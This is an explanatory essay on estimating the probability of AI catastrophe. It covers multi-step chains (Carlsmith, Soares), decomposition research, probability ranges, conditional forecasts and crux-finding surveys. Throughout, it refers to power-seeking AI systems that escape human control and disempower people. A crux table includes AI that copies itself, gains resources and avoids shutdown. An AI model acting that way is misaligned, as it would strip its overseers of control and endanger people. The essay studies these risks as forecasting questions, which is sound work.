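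By October 2023 Carlsmith had moved "somewhat" towards the superforecasters' view, but he didn't give a new number. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their track record on questions this far in the future. But he reasoned that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried.

### Do long chains make danger look too small?

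In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and given each a 50% chance, so the chance of passing all six was 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Trump got through the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

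In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes this as a typical failure of multi-stage estimates. He argues that people don't update their estimates for later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, and that they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They are also reluctant to assign probabilities like 95%, which sound overconfident, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

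Failing to learn from earlier stages can make an estimate much too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is exceptionally strong and passes each stage with a probability of 90%. Otherwise the candidate passes each with a probability of about 46%. Viewed from the start, the candidate then has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, as Silver assumed. But the chance of passing all six is about 6%, nearly four times Silver's product, because a strong candidate has an advantage at every stage. After four successes the candidate is probably the strong kind, and the chance of passing the remaining two is 59%.

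Trump's nomination campaign is a single case, and Yudkowsky picked it after the forecast had started to go wrong, so it can't show that chains usually fail. Yudkowsky had also held up blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a particularly bad example. Kaufman made a similar complaint in a reply appended to Yudkowsky's post. He said that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had looked for other routes and found none nearly as likely. He also wanted to see how such estimates had performed before anyone called the method a fallacy.

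That demand is fair, but another reader of the post explained why intending to meet it may not be enough. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storing someone would go well. If it did go well, that would suggest cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make the later stages more likely to succeed too. Kaufman had about thirty events to adjust in this way.

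Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Carlsmith's report on the grounds that splitting an estimate into more steps can lower the total, and he tested this on himself. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) first used a three-step version of the argument and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He then estimated all six steps off the cuff, and the total fell to 69%, even though he was on guard against the effect and gave two of the steps 100%. Someone who gives about 50% to every step will get about 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six.

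Carlsmith anticipated this problem and included a three-step version in his report, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he acknowledged, he had already spent a long time thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his figures consistent. A better check would be to have someone who had never seen the six-step version estimate the probabilities in the three-step one.

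Soares also wanted forecasters to write out a chain for survival. He imagined someone who thinks survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), and who therefore puts the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. If they have, say, a 30% chance when at least one is missing, the total rises to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. Breaking either outcome into requirements tends to make it look improbable, and writing both chains exposes this. Nora's 6% implies a 94% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. If her own chain for avoiding it came to 60%, she would need to reconcile the two figures before publishing.

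Some outcomes do require several things to happen. Carlsmith's example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. A forecaster who refuses to split that into steps will give it far too high a probability. AI has to arrive before it can disempower anyone, and sensible people disagree both about whether it will arrive and about whether it would then disempower people. Carlsmith thought three steps were close to the minimum for the argument and didn't accept that he had padded it with extra ones.

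Carlsmith seems right that a method whose arithmetic is true by definition shouldn't be called a "fallacy", though Soares also seems right that people use it with numbers that err in a predictable direction. The remedy is to use few steps and to look for hidden facts that would affect several of them at once. Soares and Carlsmith discussed some candidates, such as a very rapid rise in AI abilities or a general incompetence in how societies respond. If one of these would change most of the later probabilities, it should be a separate step, with another calculation for the case in which it is false.

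### Missing routes and invented ones

Carlsmith called his total a lower bound, since a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps were false. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts his view that all six conditions must hold with the view Soares later defended, that any one of several conditions would be enough for disaster.

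The missing routes matter less than this contrast suggests. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave the same six steps probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the chance of existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at 35% to 40%. The other routes add between a sixth and a third to his product, between a fifth and two-fifths to Carlsmith's, and a quarter to Nora's. These additions account for little of the gap between 5% and 77%, which comes mostly from disagreement about the steps themselves.

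Lifland also worried that readers going through Carlsmith's steps tend to picture one AI system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would get out of control. But people are safe only if no developer anywhere releases a system that does, even as more developers learn how to build one. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing an uncontrollable system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone picturing a typical developer would say 5%. Lifland recommended thinking about "win conditions", as board-game players do, by asking what stable situation people would have to reach and how likely they are to reach it.

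Carlsmith answered that this would include too much, such as misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He granted that the report could have put more emphasis on how much safety depends on every developer. Lifland was willing to leave out unrelated disasters, but maintained that even a forecast of obvious catastrophes needs some account of what a stable, safe world would look like. His point applies to Nora's second step, where her 30% has to be the probability that at least one developer releases a power-seeking system. She should say so, because a reader with one company in mind might think 30% is far too high.

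If people slightly overestimate the probability of each of many separate routes, the sum can become enormous, as the blogger TFD observes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Nora could have listed twelve other ways for AI to kill a tenth of humanity and given each a modest-sounding 1%. Her allowance for other paths would then have been 12% instead of 1.2%, and her total would have nearly tripled without her learning anything. TFD notes that few people publish such sums. More often, someone just says that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and listeners overestimate the risk themselves.

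Psychologists call a related habit partition dependence. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes it as a bias towards the "ignorance prior", which gives every category on a list an equal share of the probability. Someone who splits one category into three is therefore likely to give it more probability in total. Nora guards against this by grouping all the other paths into one entry and estimating how probable it is relative to the main path. A critic who thinks she has forgotten a path should have to say how probable it is, and whether it could happen if her four steps don't.

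### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to criticise, but might also make it less accurate. The best-known experiments tested estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and had them estimate ten figures, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed each answer directly, while others estimated its components and combined them.

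For car accidents, the typical direct guess was wrong by a factor of 93 and the typical decomposed estimate by a factor of 1.9. Decomposition helped with five of the six problems whose answers ran into the millions or billions, but it made estimates worse on three of the four with small answers. The error grew most for the number of Argentines who emigrate to the United States in a year, where the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

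MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain on the large quantities, but they get this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them is the more natural comparison, and it gives a median improvement of about four times, which is still large. They explain that people have a poor feel for huge numbers, and splitting a problem lets them avoid estimating those numbers directly. On the question about Argentine immigrants, people were as unsure of the parts as of the whole, and their errors tended to compound.

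This is not very encouraging for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Six per cent is easy to picture, and nobody has more experience of containing power-seeking AI systems than of AI catastrophe in general. Errors in the steps may well be in the same direction, since someone too relaxed about AI will probably be too relaxed at every step. If each of Nora's four figures is four-fifths of what it should be, her product is only 41% of what it should be. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide to the method, identifies multiplied estimates as especially vulnerable to correlated errors.

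*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports a more encouraging experiment, this one on probabilities. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, judging some probabilities directly and others by way of a related event. For instance, to judge the probability that a flight will be late, one might estimate a 30% chance of a storm, a 70% chance of lateness if there is a storm and a 20% chance if there isn't, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. The students answered the questionnaire more than once, and their answers were more consistent when they used the indirect method. The indirect answers also did better on a scoring rule of the same family as the Brier score.

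But the flight calculation covers both branches, storm and no storm. It takes a weighted average of two judgements, so random mistakes in them partly cancel out. A chain like Nora's multiplies probabilities along a single branch, which gives mistakes less chance to cancel. The students' results therefore support asking what happens when a step fails, as Nora did with her 1.2%, more than they support using chains in general. The students also answered questions whose answers somebody already knew, which is much easier than forecasting 2050.

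*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found almost no tests of multiplying probabilities for yes-or-no events, the method that Carlsmith and Nora use. The post quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who complained that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with direct ones. They wrote that many proposals for decomposition relied on faith, or on the fact that the method leaves an audit trail.

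Even when nobody can score a forecast, breaking it into steps is worthwhile because readers can check the reasoning. Nora can't show that her four steps made her estimate more accurate, and she shouldn't suggest that they did. But they let a reader find the 30% that affects her total most and dispute it. Each of the four figures is uncertain, and giving the total as a single number hides how much that uncertainty affects it.

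Forecasters could find out fairly soon whether splitting a question into steps improves accuracy. The post proposes that four forecasters divide up about 70 short-term questions, spend 20 minutes on each, and decide at random whether to split it into steps or answer it directly. Working in parallel, they would finish in under six hours and could score their forecasts as the questions resolved.

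## Giving a range and saying what it means

Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. This sounds more modest than saying 15%, but his listeners can't tell what the two ends of the range mean. He might be unsure about the reasoning behind his estimate, or think that no single number describes his belief. He might expect to settle on a number in that range after more thought, or be summarising what his colleagues think. An author who publishes a range should say which of these it means.

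### What a range can mean

A calculation's result is uncertain when its inputs are, so whoever makes the calculation can give each input a low and a high value and work out how much the result could change. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how cybersecurity analysts do this. They split a risk into factors, such as how often attackers strike and how much damage they do, and estimate a range of values for each. A computer then calculates the result many times, each time picking a random value for every factor. Writers on catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, usually leave their uncertainty implicit in a narrative or a set of scenarios.

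Other people give a range because they refuse to commit to a single probability, a position that philosophers call imprecise probability. Someone who says 1% to 20% in this sense has no best guess, such as 8%, within the range. If a ticket paid $1 when the event happened, they would buy it for less than 1 cent and sell it for more than 20 cents, but do neither at prices in between.

The argument for this position is that ignorance doesn't determine a single probability. Suppose four layers of protection must all fail before a catastrophe can happen. Someone with no idea whether any of them would fail might give each a 50% chance of failing, which makes the chance that all four fail about 6%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model with layers of this kind and argues that indifference should lead to a higher probability, because of how the layers relate to one another. Two equally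 ignorant people could therefore calculate different probabilities. The drawback of imprecise probability is that it often doesn't determine what to do. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, someone who believes "1% to 20%" needs a further rule, such as acting on the highest probability in the range, and their decision depends on which rule they use.

A range can also be a forecast of the author's own future opinion. An author might be 80% sure that, after a year of study, their estimate would lie between 2% and 13%. This forecast can turn out to be wrong, which makes it more useful to a critic. The author's present estimate must also equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by probability. Someone who says 6% today but expects their estimate next year to be 10% on average should already say 10%.

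Finally, a group's range describes disagreement between people, each of whom may be sure of their own answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a few high answers raise it without affecting the median. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%, though nobody believes 10%. The mean is the better summary for a reader who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right, and the median is better for one who suspects that the tenth person misread the question.

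### Why a decision still uses one figure

Suppose two experts put the chance of a disaster at 2% and 10%, and a minister thinks each is equally likely to be right. In a hundred unrelated cases like this, about fifty would carry a 2% risk and produce about one disaster, and the other fifty would carry a 10% risk and produce about five. That makes about six disasters in a hundred cases, so for a single decision the minister should treat the risk as 6%, the mean of the two estimates.

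The range shows whether more research would be worthwhile. Section 2's legislator was considering a rule that saves lives on average if the chance of a disaster is above 0.25%. A legislator who believes the chance is 6%, and that more study would leave it between 2% and 13%, can vote for the rule without waiting. If the rule caused 40 million deaths instead of one million, it would be worthwhile only above 10%. The legislator should then vote against it at 6%, but might sensibly pay for research first, because the estimate could rise above 10% and change the vote.

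The mean is enough only when people face the risk once. If a danger is equally likely to be 1% a year or 19% a year, the mean is 10%, which is the right figure for the first year. But over ten years the chance of disaster is about 49%, compared with 65% for a danger known to be 10% every year. It is lower because surviving the early years is evidence that the yearly risk is 1% rather than 19%.

Hubinger and Carlsmith both used "more than 10%", which is a lower bound and can't be used to calculate a mean. Readers can use it to justify any precaution that would be worthwhile at 10%, but not to decide whether to take one that would be worthwhile only at a higher probability. Carlsmith wrote that he gave numbers partly to make disagreement more productive, but a critic who believes the risk is 60% can't tell from "more than 10%" whether he and Carlsmith disagree.

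The lower end of a range is usually not a lower bound. If an author is 80% sure the answer lies within a range, and thinks it is equally likely to fall above or below, the author is giving a 10% chance that it falls below.

### Combining Nora's four steps

For each of her four steps, Nora asks herself what she would say after a year of studying it and arguing with her best critics. She then chooses a range that she is 80% sure would contain her answer. The table shows her ranges and the figures she calculates from them.

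| Step | Nora's figure | 80% range | Median | Factor from median to either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2050 | 80% | 60% to 95% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Developers use power-seeking systems | 30% | 10% to 60% | 24% | 2.4 |
| People lose control of them | 40% | 20% to 70% | 37% | 1.9 |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies | 50% | 30% to 80% | 49% | 1.6 |
| All four | 4.8% | 1% to 11.5% | 3.4% | 3.4 |

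Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives a range of 0.4% to 32%. That is far too wide if her errors on the steps are unrelated, because the chance of all four answers falling below their ranges would be only 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

A better method assumes that each step's error follows a lognormal distribution, so an estimate is as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by a factor of two. The median for each step is then the square root of the product of its low and high ends, and the four medians multiply to 3.4%. To combine the spreads, Nora takes the natural logarithm of each factor in the last column, squares the four results, adds them and takes the square root. This gives 1.22, and e^1.22 is about 3.4. Dividing the combined median by 3.4 gives the low end of the 80% range, about 1%, and multiplying it by 3.4 gives the high end, about 11.5%.

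More than half of the sum of squares comes from the second step, and only about 4% from the first. So if Nora wants to narrow her range, she should study the second step, which is also the one that critics have most reason to dispute.

She now has three central figures for the same path. The 3.4% is a median, so she thinks her estimate is as likely to end up above it as below it. The mean of the lognormal distribution is higher, at 5.3%, because her estimate could fall by at most 3.4 points from the median but could rise by far more. The formula is mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 1.22 ÷ 1.28, or 0.95.

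The 4.8% is the product of her original conditional probabilities, so it is already her probability for the whole path, regardless of the shape of any distribution. The 5.3% depends on assuming a lognormal shape, which is only an approximation. That shape implies, for instance, a 6% chance that the right probability for step 1 is above 100%, which is impossible.

Nora should therefore report 4.8% for this path. Adding the 1.2% she gives to all other paths brings her total back to 6%. If she treats the 1.2% as fixed, her 80% range becomes about 2% to 13%. She should mention the median only if she labels it as the median. Readers can infer from it that further study will probably lower her estimate a little, but could raise it a lot.

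But her errors may well be related. If each pair of errors has a modest correlation of 0.3, the range for the main path widens to about 0.7% to 17%. If the errors always moved together, it would be the full 0.4% to 32%. The economist Charles Manski, who calls unwarranted precision "incredible certitude", has long argued that stronger assumptions make a range narrower but less credible. One of his examples is from 2010, when American budget officials told Congress that a health care law would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. They gave a single figure, though it depended on guesses about how employers, insurers and patients would behave. Nora's narrower range holds only if her errors are independent, so she has to state that assumption beside it.

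No range over the four steps allows for the possibility that they are the wrong steps. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a disaster X, given an argument A, is

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

The second term matters most when the calculated risk is tiny, as in the physicists' estimates for the Large Hadron Collider that the paper examines. If someone calculates a risk of 1 in 30 million, but gives a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the total is about 1 in 10,000. Nora's figure is less sensitive, since a 20% chance that her steps are wrong, with a 10% risk in that case, would raise it only from 6% to 6.8%. She can't say whether a flaw is more likely to raise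 or lower her estimate, so she keeps the 6% and tells readers that the range covers only her uncertainty about the steps.

### Froolow's model and its critics

Bates posted the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in 2022 under the name Froolow, using uncertainty about each step to argue that the risk is probably low. Bates asked 42 readers of three online communities to estimate the probability of steps like Carlsmith's, but not of powerful AI arriving. For each step, a computer picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied these answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times.

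Multiplying the survey's typical answers gave 18.7%. But just over half of the simulated chains came to less than 3%, because one low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are. About 5% of the chains came to 50% or more. Bates summarised all the chains with a best estimate of 1.6%.

That summary was the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so very small values pull it down sharply. One critic imagined a bet whose probability of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, while the ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 25%. If the bet wins $80 or loses $20, someone who uses 9% will turn it down, even though it makes $5 on average.

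Another reader used one of Bates's own results to show that the overall probability must be higher than 1.6%. The risk was more than 35% in 7.6% of the chains, so those chains alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks was about 9.7%.

Bates replied that the essay was about the whole distribution, and that any average can mislead. The essay compares relying on the mean to ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person. But unlike a tailor, who can see how many legs a customer has, a government has to decide before it knows how dangerous AI is. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for pooling the opinions of equally informed people. That could justify using it on the answers to each step, but not on the final risks when the purpose is to place a bet.

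The method had two deeper problems. It drew each answer independently, so it could combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment, ignoring any tendency for the same people to be optimistic about both. Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated. Critics also objected to its fixed structure, in which disaster requires every step to happen. A model with several routes to disaster, given to the same 42 people, would probably have produced a much higher figure.

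The essay's practical advice still holds despite these objections. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is very useful to find out which. Bates found that the most informative question was whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take power. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about whether people would recover from such an attempt.

### How readers react to a range

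Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and others with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

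On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Across four of the experiments pooled together, a range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the sentence reduced it more than three times as much. A range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The last experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. Those who read "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure no less.

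Readers who saw a range without a central figure trusted the number less, by about half a point, while those who saw both did not. Readers also thought the number about equally uncertain when the range was half or twice as wide. So Nora should print 6% next to her range and say in words that 2% to 13% is wide.

These experiments concerned present facts, and people may react differently to forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 2,309 people in the UK, who read either current or projected deaths from COVID-19. Ranges did little to reduce trust in either case. But Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*,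 between 25% and 49% of participants in several older studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

This evidence suggests that giving a range is unlikely to do Nora much harm. But official statisticians can base their ranges on samples and measurements, and none of these experiments tested one person's range for an unprecedented disaster.

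### Fixed words for probabilities

Some institutions give official numerical ranges to words for probability. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% in American intelligence reports and 0% to 10% in the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A 15% risk is therefore "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale but "unlikely" (0% to 33%) on the climate panel's. Readers also don't reliably follow the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the climate panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and interpreted them more accurately when the numbers appeared beside the words.

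Such terms are also too coarse for catastrophes. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%, so a 1 in 200 chance of extinction and a 1 in 30 million chance would get the same label. But both institutions report how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is, and that practice is worth copying. Nora can say that her estimate is 6% and her evidence is weak, without changing the 6%.

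### How the form of the question changes the answer

An author's range may also be too narrow because the answer depended on how the question was asked. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) discusses an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which had surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament. Asked for a percentage, the typical respondent gave a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

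The second survey changed the format and supplied examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Karger, the institute's research director, said that in a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely". If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is strong evidence of what the public believes. In 2024 the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Those groups have more practice with probabilities and may have firmer views, but the format could still affect their answers.

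Examples can also help. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger warned that this was one case and researchers didn't yet know whether examples improve such guesses on average.

Nora can quickly test her estimate by writing it as 6%, 6 in 100 and 1 in 17, and asking whether she believes all three equally. If 1 in 17 seems absurdly high to her, she hasn't settled on an estimate yet. When she publishes, she shouldn't give her range as "1 in 50 to 1 in 8". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing "1 in X" figures may think a larger X means a larger risk. It recommends giving a percentage with a count out of 100.

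### How ranges go wrong

An author who fears being wrong can publish a range of 0.1% to 90%, which almost no argument could contradict. Forecasters of ordinary quantities discourage this with the interval score, which adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times how far the answer falls outside it. If Nora's 2% to 13% is an 80% range for her own estimate after a year's study, it can be scored the same way. It scores 11 if her later estimate is inside the range, and 11 + 10 × 2 = 31 if her later estimate is 15%. A range of 0.1% to 90% would score about 90 in both cases. Nora could cheat by refusing to change her mind, so the score means more if she publishes the reasons for her later estimate.

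Many ranges come without a statement of coverage. The "10–25%" that Shendruk and Scribner list for Dario Amodei could be a 50% range, a 95% range, or two answers he gave on different occasions. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether a later estimate of 30% would be a mild surprise or a sign that the original range was badly wrong.

Journalists may also keep only one part of the range. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles complains that "estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes". One newspaper could accurately quote Nora as saying that AI has "up to a 13% chance" of killing a tenth of humanity, and another that the risk "may be as low as 2%". She therefore puts the 6% first in the line she expects people to quote, and the range after it: a 6% chance that AI kills at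 least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, if no international halt comes first, and an 80% chance that a year's further study would leave that figure between 2% and 13%.

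## Saying in advance what evidence would change the estimate

Readers can see from Nora's range that further study could change her estimate, but not what she would have to learn. Suppose an AI system causes a fatal accident in 2028. She could call it the warning she had expected and raise her estimate, or call it an ordinary software failure and leave the estimate alone. Either response would sound reasonable by then, and so would her critics' responses. To avoid choosing an interpretation after the fact, she can write down in advance how she would respond to such an accident.

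Nora first names an event that outsiders could observe and a deadline for it. Then she gives the probability that it happens in time, and her estimates of the catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. Her event is an AI incident that no human intended and that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $2.2 billion of damage by the end of 2028. She gives it a 30% chance. If it happens, she will raise her estimate of the catastrophe from 6% to 11%.

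### Why quiet years have to count

Nora can't choose the last figure freely. Every future in which the catastrophe happens either includes the incident or doesn't, so the probabilities of those two kinds of future must add up to her present estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(incident) × P(catastrophe | incident) + P(no incident) × P(catastrophe | no incident)

As with her range, her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to today's 6%. She gives the incident a 30% chance of happening, and it would raise her estimate by 5 points, to 11%. Let x be her estimate if the incident doesn't happen. Then 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × x, so x is 0.027 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.9%, which is about 2.1 points below today's estimate.

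Under the averaging constraint, if an accident would raise someone's estimate of AI risk, a period without accidents must lower it, at least slightly. People who warn about AI often violate this by saying that an accident would confirm their fears but a few quiet years would prove nothing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a forecaster who worked out the constraint alone. This person had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.000001%, then guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing that number within seven years, almost certainly upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low," the forecaster said, and immediately multiplied it by ten.

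The constraint also limits how far an event can raise the estimate. The estimate without the incident can't fall below zero, so Nora's estimate with it can't exceed 0.06 ÷ 0.3, or 20%. If she wanted to say 25%, she would have to raise her 6% or lower her 30%. Such mistakes seem to be rare among careful people. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of conditional forecasts and asked forecasters to revise the impossible ones, after which only six were still impossible.

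Her estimate should fall gradually as time passes without an incident, rather than stay at 6% until the last day of 2028 and then drop. If the risk of an incident is the same in both years and none occurs in 2027, the chance of one in 2028 is about 16%. Her estimate at the end of 2027 should then be 0.16 × 11% + 0.84 × 3.9%, or about 5%, unless she has learned something else.

Nora's 6% assumes that no international halt comes first, so strictly speaking her other three figures must assume this too. A serious incident might frighten governments into a halt, which would make incidents slightly rarer among the futures her estimate covers. She thinks this effect is too small to change her rounded figure of 30%.

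She also shows where the extra five percentage points come from. The incident would be weak evidence about when powerful AI will arrive or how many people would die after a loss of control, so she leaves the first and last of her four steps unchanged. It would raise her probability that developers use power-seeking systems from 30% to 45%, and her probability that people then fail to contain them from 40% to 50%. The probability of the main path becomes 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 9%. She raises her allowance for other paths from 1.2% to 2%, which brings the total to 11%. A critic who thinks a disaster on this scale would make people better at containing AI can dispute the 50%.

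### How strong the evidence is

An incident is evidence of a coming catastrophe only if it is more likely when a catastrophe is coming than when one isn't. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and we can calculate it from Nora's figures. Her probability that both the incident and the catastrophe happen is 0.3 × 0.11, or 3.3%. That is 55% of her 6% probability of catastrophe, so she thinks the incident is 55% likely if a catastrophe is coming. Her probability that the incident happens without a catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.89, or 26.7%. That is about 28.4% of the remaining 94%, so she thinks the incident is about 28.4% likely if no catastrophe is coming. Dividing 55% by 28.4% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

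Anyone can apply this ratio to their own starting point by multiplying it by the odds:

odds after the incident = odds before × likelihood ratio

Nora's 6% is odds of 0.064 to 1. Multiplying by 1.94 (the ratio before rounding) gives 0.124 to 1, which is 11%. A reader who starts at 1% and accepts her ratio should go to 1.9%, and one who starts at 40% should go to 56%. Readers this far apart on the danger can still agree on how strong the evidence from an incident would be. If they don't, they can argue about the ratio, which is more specific than the overall probability.

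Asking for the 55% and the 28% separately is useful because people tend to think only about the first. An accident can be what one would expect on the way to disaster and still not be evidence of it, if complicated software would probably have caused one anyway. A sceptic who believes that widespread use of AI makes a $2.2 billion accident 55% likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming has a likelihood ratio of 1, so such an accident shouldn't change the sceptic's estimate.

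### A search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate or narrow a disagreement between two people. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough search for cruxes about AI catastrophe, to follow up on the institute's 2022 tournament. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would settle the matter.

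They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI systems rule over a large human population wouldn't count. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and the median worried participant at 25%.

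The participants argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. These discussions produced about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions were worded more carefully and got about an hour of each participant's time. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers then used the averaging constraint to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

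The table gives median answers to some of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not come from one person or satisfy the constraint exactly.

| By 2030 | Worried: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
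| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 32% / 22% | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
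| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The second row is the closest to Nora's incident, though it requires a larger disaster. The median risk in the worried group was about 1.5 times as high with the disaster as without it, and among the sceptics it was 2.5 times as high. Nora's 11% is 2.8 times her 3.9%. A critic could fairly ask why she treats a smaller incident as stronger evidence than either group treated the larger one.

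### Measuring how much an answer would teach

A question can be a poor crux because its answer wouldn't change anyone's mind, or because everyone already knows the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two considerations in a measure called value of information. It is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to improve their logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. For an event E and a catastrophe C,

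value of information = P(E) × D(P(C | E), P(C)) + P(not E) × D(P(C | not E), P(C))

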